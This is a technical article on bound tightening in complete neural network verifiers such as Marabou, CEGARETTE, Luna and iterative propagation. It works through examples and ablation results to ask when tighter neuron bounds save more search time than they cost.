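# Does bound tightening pay for itself? Ablation experiments on Marabou and related neural network verifiers

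## Bound tightening, unstable neurons and the cost of search

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it fails. A typical requirement is that an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. There are infinitely many such changes, so testing cannot cover them all, and a verifier has to analyze the whole set at once. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Marabou, an open-source tool developed mainly at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is complete for networks whose activation functions consist of straight pieces.

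Complete verifiers split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. To keep that number down, they also compute lower and upper bounds on the value each neuron can take. Tighter bounds rule out cases, but computing them takes time the solver could have spent on the cases themselves. Whether a particular bound tightening procedure saves more time than it takes depends on the network, the property and the rest of the solver. Researchers therefore study it with ablations, running the same solver on the same problems with the procedure switched on, switched off or replaced by another.

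### The query and the search

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) defines the query given to a verifier as a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of outputs, which usually describe unsafe behaviour. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some allowed input leads to an output in the unsafe set, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if none does. UNSAT therefore means that the property holds.

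Activation functions make verification difficult. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of earlier neurons, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, x). A ReLU's output equals its input in the active phase and is zero in the inactive phase. Each phase is linear, so once the phase of every ReLU is known, the network reduces to one linear function of its inputs, and linear programming can answer the query quickly.

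Suppose the solver has proved that a ReLU's input lies between l and u. For every allowed input, the neuron is active if l is at least zero and inactive if u is at most zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning the bounds don't determine its phase. The solver can then make a case split, which creates one subproblem with the neuron active and another with it inactive. Repeated splits form a search tree whose nodes are the subproblems.

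Splitting on every unstable neuron would take far too long on most networks, so solvers first try an approximation. The usual one for an unstable ReLU with input x and output y keeps three linear constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Together these constraints enclose a triangle that contains the true bent line and some impossible points. Tightening the bounds shrinks the triangle, which improves the approximation even when it doesn't decide the neuron's phase. With l = −1 and u = 3, the constraints allow an output as high as 0.75 when the input is 0, where the true output is 0. Raising l to −0.1 reduces the error at that point to about 0.1, though the neuron is still unstable.

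Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) give pseudocode for the standard loop in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. At each node, the solver tightens bounds, then solves the relaxed problem. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the exact one, and the solver closes the node as UNSAT. If the relaxed solution also satisfies the true activation functions, it is a counterexample and the whole search stops with SAT. Otherwise, the solver splits on a neuron and repeats the loop on both subproblems. It can report UNSAT for the query only after closing every branch.

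### One neuron under different bounds

A network with a single input shows how much the choice of tightening method can matter. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let

z = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1).

The first ReLU receives values in [1, 3] and the second receives values in [0, 2], so both are always active. Interval propagation computes each layer's bounds from the previous layer's bounds alone, so it gives z a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 and an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3. A ReLU that takes z as input is therefore unstable, and the solver may have to split on it.

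The lower limit of −1 would need x to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second. Interval propagation cannot exclude this because it does not track that both terms depend on the same x. Symbolic bounds keep the expressions in x, so z = (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1. The following ReLU is therefore active with output 1, and no neurons are left to split.

The cancellation is exact here only because both ReLUs have known phases. If the input range widens to [−2, 1], the second ReLU becomes unstable, with an input between −1 and 2. Interval propagation now gives z in [−2, 3]. The triangle relaxation of the second ReLU has an upper line of 2(x + 2)/3 and a lower line of x + 1. Substituting the upper line gives z ≥ (x + 2)/3 ≥ 0, and substituting the lower line gives z ≤ 1. The resulting range [0, 1] is exact, and the following ReLU is again active. In larger networks the errors from many such lines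 add up and the bounds are rarely exact, so methods that use more computation can still tighten them.

### The analyses available in Marabou

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the network-level reasoner, a component that records the network's layers and uses that record to tighten bounds. It offers seven analyses, three of which need no external tools. Interval bound propagation is the layer-by-layer calculation just shown. Symbolic bound propagation carries linear expressions forward so that shared terms can cancel. DeepPoly, Marabou's default, is equivalent to the CROWN method. It gives each activation one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, then substitutes these back layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

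The other four need an external linear programming (LP) solver, and Marabou interfaces with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer. LP-based tightening minimizes and maximizes each neuron's value over a linear relaxation of the network. Forward-backward analysis also solves linear programs, but it reasons both forward from the inputs and backward from the output condition. MILP-based tightening optimizes over an exact encoding of the network, a mixed-integer linear program in which a binary variable represents the phase of each unstable ReLU. Iterative propagation attempts to fix ReLU phases by trial solving.

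The reasoner runs on the latest bounds whenever the search reaches a new state, and it returns its results directly to the search. A case split narrows the bounds of one neuron, so an analysis that failed to decide some later neuron at the root may succeed a few levels down. However, running the default analysis at every node adds computation throughout the search, and some methods are too slow to run that often. When Shmuel and Katz added a slower procedure to Marabou, they ran it only before the first split and kept DeepPoly for the rest of the tree.

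Marabou would still tighten bounds with the reasoner switched off. A preprocessing pass propagates bounds through all the constraints before the search begins, and the simplex algorithm, which solves the linear relaxations, derives more bounds as it runs. Wu and colleagues took the results of their 2022 experiments as a sign that DeepPoly does not make the simplex-derived bounds redundant. An ablation of one analysis therefore measures what it adds to the bounds the solver gets from other sources, and the result could differ in a solver with fewer of those sources.

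### When the saving exceeds the cost

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, examined this trade-off by plotting the computation spent on bounding against the number of branches. They found that their methods needed more computation per node but far fewer nodes.

Take first root tightening, which happens once, before the first split. Let the search need N₀ nodes without it and N₁ nodes with it, at t seconds per node, and let the tightening itself take R seconds. It pays if

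R < t(N₀ − N₁).

If each node takes 0.05 seconds, a root procedure that takes 60 seconds saves time only if it removes more than 1,200 nodes. It cannot save time on a query that the plain solver finishes in 500 nodes, or 25 seconds, no matter how tight the bounds are. The same procedure can therefore look wasteful on a benchmark of easy queries and valuable on a benchmark of hard ones.

Tightening at every node adds c seconds to each node that remains. The search takes N₀t seconds without it and N₁(t + c) seconds with it, so it pays if

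N₁/N₀ < t/(t + c).

For example, a search of 4,000 nodes at 0.05 seconds each takes 200 seconds. If tightening adds 0.03 seconds per node, it must reduce the tree to 2,500 nodes to break even. Reducing the tree to 3,000 nodes would remove a quarter of the search but increase the total time to 240 seconds.

The break-even ratio also depends on how fast the rest of the solver is. Marabou 2.0 represents a case split as a change to variable bounds, where earlier versions added equations. Wu and colleagues found that this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. If t in the example fell from 0.05 to 0.025 seconds while c stayed at 0.03, the break-even point would drop from 2,500 nodes to about 1,800. Faster tightening code raises the break-even point. A better data structure made Marabou's preprocessing pass about 60 times faster without changing the bounds it computes.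 An ablation on an old version of a solver can therefore give the wrong answer for a new version, even if the node counts are identical.

Bound tightening pays for itself in some published results but not in others. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds two kinds of tightening to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. Relaxed clipping uses linear constraints to shrink the box of allowed inputs. Complete clipping also uses the constraints to tighten the bounds of individual unstable neurons. The table compares relaxed clipping alone with the full pipeline on two benchmarks from the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP. The times are totals over verified queries, and both configurations verified 194 queries on nn4sys and 40 on lsnc. The last two columns are time divided by nodes.

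| Benchmark | Nodes, relaxed only | Nodes, full pipeline | Time, relaxed only | Time, full pipeline | Break-even node ratio | Actual node ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn4sys | 2,300,894 | 2,141,288 | 1,166 s | 2,846 s | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| lsnc | 66,412,652 | 5,334,421 | 98 s | 84 s | 0.094 | 0.080 |

With complete clipping, the average time per node on nn4sys rose about 2.6-fold, so clipping could save time only by shrinking the tree below roughly 880,000 nodes, and the tree stayed far larger than that. On lsnc, the time per node rose more than tenfold, but clipping still saved a little time overall because it removed 92% of the nodes. These averages are rough because they spread each query's start-up time over its nodes.

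The formulas treat t and c as constants, but both can vary during a real search. A node deep in the tree has fewer open phases than the root and may take less time to process. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) observed in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that each further split tends to improve the bounds less as the search descends, so at some depth extra work on bounds becomes more worthwhile than splitting again. Their solver increases the number of bounding iterations during the search when the estimated improvement, divided by the added running time, exceeds the improvement expected from branching.

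The formulas fit SAT queries least well. The search ends at the first counterexample, so the number of nodes depends on which branch the solver enters first. Changing the bounds can change that order, which can make the search shorter or longer.

### The worst case and the trees that solvers build

A query with U unstable ReLUs has up to 2^U combinations of phases. Zhou and colleagues therefore give a worst case for any exact verifier that distinguishes phases, in which the number of subproblems grows as 2^U and the running time grows as 2^U times the time needed to bound one node. Fixing the phases of ten unstable neurons before the search divides this worst case by 1,024. This is the usual argument for counting unstable neurons, and it is sound for the worst case.

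In practice, solvers build much smaller trees. The solver closes a node as soon as the relaxation has no solution, usually long before every neuron's phase is fixed. One split can also fix the phases of other neurons, because the new constraint tightens the bounds in later layers. Many combinations of phases match no allowed input, and some unstable neurons have so little influence on the output that the solver never needs to split on them.

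The 2022 experiments of Wu and colleagues illustrate the gap between the worst case and actual search. One test used two networks, with 512 and 688 ReLUs. On the UNSAT queries that every setting solved, the search visited an average of about 5,600 to 12,900 states, depending on the setting. If only a tenth of the 512 ReLUs were unstable, the worst case would already exceed 2 × 10¹⁵ subproblems. Search trees were similarly small for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou's proof certificates for 113 ACAS Xu queries had a little over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query, fewer than 14 unstable neurons could generate in the worst case. Both averages exclude queries that the solver failed to finish, whose trees may be far larger.

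So fixing ten neurons does not necessarily shrink the search tree a thousandfold. The tree may hardly shrink at all if the solver would never have split on those neurons. Tightening can also shrink the tree without fixing any neurons, by making the triangles smaller.

### What the experiments measure

Ablations of bound tightening report some combination of unstable neurons, nodes, running time and solved queries. The number of unstable neurons left after tightening is the most direct measure, and it does not depend on the branching heuristic when counted at the root. However, it changes only when a bound crosses zero, so it does not reflect tightening that leaves a neuron unstable.

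The number of nodes measures how tightening affects the search, and it does not depend on the speed of the machine. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, note that the number of subproblems often approximates the total time spent on bounding well. They are comparing splitting methods, which all take roughly the same time per node. An ablation of tightening changes the time per node, so the number of nodes no longer approximates the total time well.

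Even a change outside the tightening pass can separate nodes from time. Wu and colleagues varied how many rejected moves a local search at each node may make before the solver splits. With a limit of three, the average UNSAT query took 6,122 states and 83.6 seconds, and with a limit of four it took 5,586 states and 108.1 seconds. The smaller tree was the slower one. (They give 95 as the number of UNSAT queries that all settings solved, although no setting in their table solved more than 91, so the exact sample is uncertain.)

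Users care about running time, but comparing it requires a rule for queries that hit the time limit. Many papers average over the queries that each configuration solved. This misleads when two configurations solve different sets, because solving an extra hard query raises a configuration's average, while failing on it leaves the average unchanged.

Shmuel and Katz tested Marabou on 36 queries about a network of 14 layers with 28 neurons each. With its default DeepPoly, Marabou solved 26 queries at an average of 16 seconds. With the new root procedure, it solved 29 at an average of 1,321 seconds. The second average is more than eighty times the first, but three slow queries could account for the whole difference. If the 29 include the same 26, and these still took about 16 seconds each, the three additional queries averaged about 12,600 seconds, which is plausible under the limit of 14,100.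 It is impossible to tell from the published averages whether this is what happened or whether the procedure also slowed the easy queries.

Total runtime over solved queries has the same defect. On an image-recognition network with 1,024 ReLUs, the linear-programming baseline of Wu and colleagues solved 24 of 90 queries in 514 seconds. With their local search added, the same solver solved 36 in 4,356 seconds.

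One remedy is to compare times only on queries that both configurations solved. This is fair to both, but it discards every query where tightening decided whether the verifier answered or timed out, and those are often the queries the procedure was designed to solve. Another remedy is to count each unsolved query at the full time limit. For the 36 queries of Shmuel and Katz, that gives an average of about 3,810 seconds with the new procedure and about 3,930 with DeepPoly, so the order reverses and the difference nearly disappears. However, this average depends on the chosen limit, since a longer one would increase the time counted for each unsolved query.

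The number of solved queries avoids averaging but depends just as much on the time limit. In Wu and colleagues' plot of queries solved against time allowed for all their benchmarks, a rival verifier, ERAN, was ahead at short limits, and their own configurations overtook it only beyond 30 seconds. They suggest that their solver spends longer at each node, and that splitting immediately may be better on easy queries.

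## Interval, symbolic and DeepPoly bounds compared in Marabou-based solvers

The most direct comparison of interval propagation, symbolic bounds and DeepPoly with Marabou comes from a system that uses the bounds in an unusual place.

### Three kinds of bounds in CEGARETTE

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) presents CEGARETTE, which gives Marabou a smaller, abstract network to verify in place of the original. It extends CEGAR-NN, an earlier system that sorts neurons by whether raising their value raises or lowers the output, then merges neurons of the same type within a layer. CEGAR-NN sets the merged weights so that, on every input, the abstract network's output is at least as large as the original's.

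Suppose the query is whether the output can exceed a threshold c. If the abstract network cannot exceed c, neither can the original, and the answer is UNSAT. Otherwise, CEGAR-NN runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original output is at or below c, the counterexample is spurious, so CEGAR-NN splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. With many spurious counterexamples, this process can take longer than verifying the original network directly.

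CEGARETTE tries to avoid them by raising the threshold c. If merging raises the output by at least d on every allowed input, it is enough to show that the abstract network's output stays at or below c + d. To find a safe d, CEGARETTE takes a lower bound on the abstract network's output and subtracts an upper bound on the original's, using zero if the result is negative. The experiment varied the method that computes these two bounds.

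The paper's example is a network with one input, between 20 and 21, and two hidden neurons. Their input weights are 10 and 1, and their output weights are 3 and 4, so the output lies between 680 and 714. Merging the two neurons keeps the larger input weight, 10, and adds the output weights to get 7. The abstract output then lies between 1,400 and 1,470. With a threshold of 800, the original network is safe, but the abstract output always exceeds the threshold. Here d is 1,400 − 714 = 686, which raises the threshold to 1,486. This is above the abstract network's maximum output, so Marabou can return UNSAT without refinement.

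Even a small loss of precision matters in this example. If a looser method put the original network's maximum at 740 instead of 714, the new threshold would be 1,460, and the abstract network would exceed it near the top of the input range. An upper bound of 1,400 or more would leave the threshold at 800, the same as without CEGARETTE.

The bounds therefore affect how coarse the abstract query is only through the threshold, and they don't decide which neurons to merge. Cohen and colleagues also didn't vary the tightening that Marabou performs while solving each abstract query.

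The comparison used 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, and 20 robustness properties per network, for a total of 900 queries. Each query ran on one processor core with a two-hour limit. The last row of the table shows CEGAR-NN, which never changes the threshold.

| Bounds used to set the threshold | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 397 | 463 |
| Symbolic | 851 | 49 |
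| DeepPoly | 833 | 67 |
| None (CEGAR-NN) | 397 | 501 |

The interval row accounts for only 860 queries and the CEGAR-NN row for 898, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even if CEGARETTE had solved all 40 missing queries with interval bounds, its total would have been 437, about half the total for either of the other methods.

With interval bounds, CEGARETTE solved the same number of queries as CEGAR-NN, probably because the bounds become so wide over six hidden layers that d is almost always zero. Cohen and colleagues similarly attribute the result to loose bounds, which they say led to long sequences of spurious counterexamples and refinements. They don't report the values of d, which would show whether the thresholds moved.

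The difference between symbolic bounds and DeepPoly is much smaller, at 18 queries (2% of the benchmark). Cohen and colleagues attribute it to speed, since DeepPoly is more precise but takes longer, but they give no running times for the three configurations. CEGARETTE computes these bounds once for each abstract query rather than at every node of Marabou's search, and two hours is a long time for networks of this size. DeepPoly's running time could explain the extra timeouts only if it were very slow or there were very many refinements.

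Chance could also explain the difference of 18 queries. Each method can produce a different d, so Marabou may receive a different query each time, and Cohen and colleagues warn that slight changes to a query can lead to very different search paths and running times. A difference this small in a single run is weak evidence that symbolic bounds are better for CEGARETTE, and very little evidence of which method Marabou should use inside its own search. The gap of more than 400 queries between interval bounds and the others is far too large to attribute to chance.

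### What the higher threshold cost and saved

Cohen and colleagues chose symbolic bounds for their main comparison with CEGAR-NN. Both systems used Marabou and the same code for merging neurons, so this comparison is an ablation of the threshold change. It covered ACAS Xu and three networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits, with a limit of three days per query. Of the queries that both systems solved, the last two columns count those on which each system was faster.

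| Networks | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Solved, CEGAR-NN | Solved, CEGARETTE | CEGAR-NN faster | CEGARETTE faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 | 300 | 397 | 851 | 272 | 115 |
| MNIST-1 | 5 | 144 | 396 | 576 | 127 | 252 |
| MNIST-2 | 6 | 320 | 230 | 718 | 83 | 134 |
| MNIST-3 | 15 | 224 | 595 | 529 | 195 | 263 |

(The number of MNIST queries is unclear. The text gives a total of 2,010, but the solved and timed-out queries add up to 2,306 for each system.)

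On ACAS Xu, the higher threshold more than doubled the number of solved queries, yet CEGAR-NN was faster on 70% of the shared queries in the table. CEGAR-NN could already solve those queries within two hours, so they left the least room for improvement. Cohen and colleagues also plotted solved queries against time allowed. The two systems solved similar numbers at short limits, and CEGARETTE solved more at longer ones.

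It is less clear that the higher threshold worked by reducing refinement, as intended. Among queries that both systems solved, CEGARETTE needed fewer refinement steps on 467 MNIST queries and CEGAR-NN on 7, but on ACAS Xu CEGARETTE needed fewer on 2 and CEGAR-NN on 73. This comparison excludes the roughly 450 additional ACAS Xu queries that CEGARETTE solved, where the higher threshold may still have prevented many refinements.

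CEGARETTE solved 66 fewer queries than CEGAR-NN on MNIST-3. Cohen and colleagues cite this network as an example of how unpredictable search paths can be. It is also by far the deepest of the four, and relaxation errors tend to grow with depth, so the symbolic bounds may often have been too loose to raise the threshold. The values of d would also help distinguish between these explanations.

### How errors build up in back-substitution

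DeepPoly also loses precision as networks get deeper. To bound a neuron from below, it replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. When it reaches the inputs, it takes the minimum of the resulting expression over the input box.

Each replacement adds an error equal to the gap between the ReLU and its line, multiplied by the size of the coefficient. The gap varies with the input, so the final minimum can fall at an input where the gaps are large and the neuron's true value is well above its minimum.

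For a small example, let x lie in [−1, 1] and let

z = ReLU(x) − ½ ReLU(x + 1) + ½.

The second ReLU is always active, so z = ReLU(x) − x/2, which equals |x|/2 and lies between 0 and ½. Interval propagation gives [−½, 1½]. DeepPoly replaces the first ReLU with linear bounds. The upper bound is (x + 1)/2, which gives z ≤ ½, the exact maximum.

There is a choice for the lower line, because any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. As LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, standard implementations set α to 1 if the neuron's upper bound is at least as large as the absolute value of its lower bound, and to 0 otherwise. Here both are 1, so the slope is 1. Substituting gives

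z ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ −½.

The minimum occurs at x = −1, where the true value of z is ½, so the bound is off by 1 there. A slope of 0 gives z ≥ −x/2, whose minimum is also −½. With either slope, a ReLU that takes z as input appears unstable. With a slope of ½, the x terms cancel and the lower bound is exactly 0, which fixes that ReLU as active.

*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this imprecision by formulating the errors that arise during back-substitution and minimizing them to obtain tighter bounds. The proof-of-concept tool compared favourably with leading verifiers that use back-substitution, but the tools differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bounds as an ablation would. Wu and colleagues do not list the method among Marabou 2.0's seven network-level analyses.

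### Optimized slopes in Luna

A more widely used method, α-CROWN, reduces the error by adjusting the slopes with gradient descent. In the example above, the lower bound on z is −|α − ½|. A step from the standard slope of 1 to 0.7 would raise the bound from −0.5 to −0.2, and further steps would bring it close to 0. In a large network, α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the unstable ReLUs together, and the best slope for one depends on the others.

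α-CROWN is the bounding method behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in the two most recent competitions that LeCates and Wu consider. Both rely on auto_LiRPA, a Python library. Marabou is written in C++, and calling Python from it is awkward and adds start-up time. Luna is a C++ implementation of α-CROWN that can also compute interval and ordinary CROWN bounds.

Luna starts with interval propagation to find the unstable neurons, then runs backward passes to tighten the bounds on each activation layer's inputs. It skips these passes where the interval bounds are already exact or no neuron is unstable. After a final pass from the output, it adjusts the slopes, recomputing the CROWN analysis at every step. It optimizes the lower and upper output bounds separately because they usually need different slopes. With the 20 steps used in the experiments, optimizing both takes about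 40 analyses, compared with one for ordinary CROWN.

The optimizer targets only the output bound, so it can loosen an earlier layer's bounds if that temporarily improves the output bound. Looser bounds can make more neurons unstable and worsen the bounds on later layers. Luna prevents this by keeping the tightest bounds found so far for each neuron, while passing gradients through as if it had not replaced the current bounds. LeCates and Wu list this among three design decisions that contribute to the difference in precision between Luna and auto_LiRPA. They do not switch off any of the three, so the contribution of each is unmeasured.

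The comparison of the two tools covered 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2025, a total of 2,004 queries. Both tools ran α-CROWN with 20 steps and the same learning rate, on 40 processor cores with a 300-second limit. The table shows five of the benchmarks. Width is the average distance between the lower and upper output bounds. The averages for width and time include only queries that both tools finished.

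| Benchmark | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | Seconds, Luna | Seconds, auto_LiRPA | Finished, Luna | Finished, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 867.42 | 882.90 | 1.41 | 6.19 | 184 of 184 | 184 of 184 |
| LinearizeNN | 43.44 | 48.53 | 2.96 | 6.59 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 207.98 | 213.18 | 18.63 | 45.03 | 32 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 44.88 | 136.59 | 170 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
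| CORA | 12,073.43 | 12,067.97 | 8.37 | 9.53 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

Luna had the lower average time on all 11 benchmarks. Its bounds were tighter on five, equal on four and very slightly looser on two (CIFAR-100 and CORA). The largest reduction in bound width was about 10%, on LinearizeNN, a set of networks that approximate controllers. The reduction on ACAS Xu was under 2%.

Much of the time Luna saves on small networks is start-up time. In a separate test on two tiny networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8, nearly all of it start-up. Subtracting these times from the ACAS Xu results leaves roughly 0.9 seconds for Luna and 1.4 for auto_LiRPA, which makes Luna about 1.5 times as fast instead of more than four times. This matters for a complete verifier, which would start the bounding code once and could then call it thousands of times. On CIFAR-100, start-up explains little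 of the difference, and Luna was still about three times as fast.

With a GPU, both tools finished every query, including those on the large CIFAR-100 networks that auto_LiRPA could not finish on CPUs. But Luna's average time on ACAS Xu rose from 1.41 seconds on CPUs to 3.94 seconds with a GPU.

The width averages are also hard to interpret. On ACAS Xu, an average near 900 mostly reflects queries with very wide outputs, where the two tools gave almost identical results. The tools differed more on properties 3 and 4, where the bounds were narrower than about 1 and the network has to separate outputs that are close together. A small change in the bounds could decide such a query but barely affects the average. LeCates and Wu count a query as finished whether the tool verified the property or returned "unknown", and they don't report how many were verified. Their results therefore don't show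 whether Luna's tighter bounds helped it verify any additional properties.

Both tools run α-CROWN, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much optimizing the slopes improves on ordinary CROWN, although Luna can compute both. That comparison would be the relevant one for Marabou, because its default is equivalent to ordinary CROWN. LeCates and Wu have not tested Luna inside a complete search, and they describe integrating it into verifiers such as Marabou as ongoing work.

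Running time could be a problem if Marabou ran Luna with these settings at every node. At 0.9 seconds per analysis, a search of 1,000 nodes would spend 15 minutes on bounds alone, using 40 cores. A solver could take fewer optimization steps or run α-CROWN only before the first split, but the times and bound widths measured so far are not enough to tell whether either change would save Marabou more time than the analysis takes.

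### Marabou 2.0 against an early version

Old and new versions of Marabou differ in their default bounding method, among other things. Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version that used symbolic bounds, on 745 queries from four applications: robot navigation, image classification under haze, activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of a digit classifier's decisions. Each query was limited to one core, 8 GB of memory and one hour, and Marabou 2.0 ran without external solvers. It was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version.

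These results show that the solver improved, but they can't isolate DeepPoly's contribution. Marabou 2.0 also has the faster preprocessing and case splits described earlier. At each node, it runs DeepSoI instead of Reluplex, the procedure used in the early version. DeepSoI is a local search aimed at reducing the total violation of the activation functions, and it also helps choose the next neuron to split. Any of these changes could affect the number of nodes, the time per node or both.

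The effect was uneven across individual robot navigation queries. The solving time for one UNSAT query fell from 1,037 seconds to 56, while another's fell only from 42 to 33 and a third's rose from 0.5 to 1.1. The changes varied far more for SAT queries, whose solving times depend heavily on search order. Marabou 2.0 took 0.5 seconds to find one counterexample that had taken the early version 1,763, but 10.5 seconds to find another that the early version had found in 0.1.

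The published evaluation of Marabou 2.0 compares it only with the earlier version. Marabou 2.0 includes both symbolic bounds and DeepPoly, so running it twice on the same queries, once with each, would be a better test of the bounds.

### Proof production with some tightening switched off

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou to produce a certificate for each UNSAT answer, so that a simple separate program can check it. The paper's experiment ran Marabou with several of its tightening procedures switched off, but not to measure their effect.

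The certificate has to justify the bounds that Marabou used to close each branch. Suppose a ReLU's input is b = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Then b is at least 1. If a case split has made the ReLU inactive, b must also be at most 0, so the branch is contradictory. The certificate can prove this with the one equation that gave the lower bound. For longer derivations, it stores multipliers that combine the original equations into one that no values within the bounds can satisfy.

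Marabou therefore has to keep a justification for every tightened bound. Isac and colleagues added this record-keeping to the interval tightening that works on individual simplex equations, and to some rules for tightening bounds across a ReLU. They didn't have time to cover the rest of Marabou's bound propagation, so they turned it off for the experiments, except for preprocessing, which ran before Marabou began to record the proof.

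Isac and colleagues tested 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which 113 returned UNSAT. Producing the certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average. This is the added time for recording proofs, and it probably excludes the effect of the missing tightening, since the description of the experiments implies that the baseline also ran without it. They do not report a run with all of Marabou's tightening enabled, so it is unclear whether the missing procedures would have saved or wasted time on these queries.

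The search trees mentioned earlier, with about 13,000 leaves per query, have the same limitation because they came from these certificates. Marabou with its full set of tightening procedures might have built smaller trees. Marabou 2.0 can still produce proofs only with a subset of its features, and LeCates and Wu list proof production as future work for Luna.

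## Fixing ReLU phases by trial solving before the search

Iterative propagation uses the solver itself, whereas DeepPoly and α-CROWN rely on linear bounds. It assumes a phase for one ReLU, runs the solver for a few seconds, and fixes the ReLU to the opposite phase if the solver proves the assumption impossible. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a preprocessing step for Marabou.

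Iterative propagation came out of work on Split-and-Conquer, a Marabou mode that divides a query into subqueries and solves them on several processor cores. If a subquery exceeds its time limit, Marabou divides it again and gives the parts a longer limit. Splitting works best when the two halves are about equally hard, but with many ReLUs, the solver refutes one phase quickly and takes almost as long on the other as on the whole query. Splitting on such a ReLU helps little, and the solver may have to refute the same easy phase in many branches. Iterative propagation tries to refute it once, before the search.

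### The procedure

1. Take a ReLU whose phase is still undecided.
2. Add a constraint that puts it in the phase that looks easier to refute.
3. Run the solver on this stricter query with a short time limit, which was two seconds in the main experiments.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, fix the ReLU in the opposite phase. If the solver runs out of time, leave the ReLU undecided.
5. After trying every undecided ReLU, start another pass if this one fixed anything. Otherwise, stop.

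Wu and colleagues chose the phase in step 2 using a measure they call polarity. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, polarity is (l + u)/(u − l), which is positive when more of the range lies above zero than below. The trial assumes the inactive phase if the polarity is positive and the active phase if it is negative, because the narrower range should lead to tighter bounds in later layers and a quicker contradiction.

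Fixing a phase this way cannot lose a counterexample, since the UNSAT answer proves that no counterexample has the neuron in the other phase. A timeout proves nothing. A SAT answer would settle the original query, because a trial only adds a constraint. Wu and colleagues ignore this case because, they say, it only arises for very easy queries.

Later passes can fix phases that earlier ones could not, because each fixed phase tightens the bounds on other neurons. However, the procedure always ends with a pass that fixes nothing, so even a query in which it fixes no phases requires one full pass.

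### Why a trial can fix a neuron that forward bounds cannot

Let x lie in [−1, 3] and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1).

Suppose the query is whether y can reach 1.5. The second ReLU is always active. The first is unstable because x can be positive or negative, so even exact forward bounds cannot fix its phase. Ruling out one of its phases requires using the output condition.

Adding the output condition to the triangle relaxation is not enough to fix the phase here. The upper line of the first ReLU is 3(x + 1)/4, so y is at most 7(x + 1)/4. Requiring y ≥ 1.5 therefore gives x ≥ −1/7, which still allows both phases.

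The polarity of the first ReLU is (−1 + 3)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, so the trial assumes that it is inactive. Then x is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so y is at most 1. The trial therefore ends in UNSAT, and the procedure fixes the first ReLU as active. Both phases are now known, so the solver doesn't need to split on either ReLU.

The trial succeeds because assuming a phase replaces the triangle relaxation with an exact line. In a larger network, the solver can also split on other neurons during the trial, so it can refute phases that the relaxation allows.

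### Wall-clock time and processor time

Each trial adds one constraint to a shared query and can run independently of the others, so different cores can test different neurons at the same time. However, a trial already in progress cannot, until the next pass, use a phase that another core has just fixed.

With U undecided ReLUs, a limit of τ seconds per trial and p cores, a pass takes at most about Uτ/p seconds of wall-clock time but up to Uτ seconds of processor time. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were undecided and every trial reached the two-second limit, a pass would take 75 seconds on eight cores and use ten minutes of processor time.

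An early version of the 2020 paper reports the average wall-clock time of the whole procedure on 120 queries, 40 from each of three network families, with 32 cores per query. The last column of the table is that time multiplied by 32, the most processor time the trials could have used.

| Limit per trial | ReLUs fixed | Wall-clock time | Processor time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20.4% | 22 s | 704 s |
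| 2 s | 21.0% | 31 s | 992 s |
| 4 s | 22.6% | 49 s | 1,568 s |
| 8 s | 27.2% | 79 s | 2,528 s |
| 16 s | 29.8% | 128 s | 4,096 s |

Even one-second trials fixed about a fifth of the ReLUs. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 seconds fixed another 2.6%, or about eight neurons in a network of 300. It added only 49 seconds of wall-clock time per query, but up to 26 minutes of processor time.

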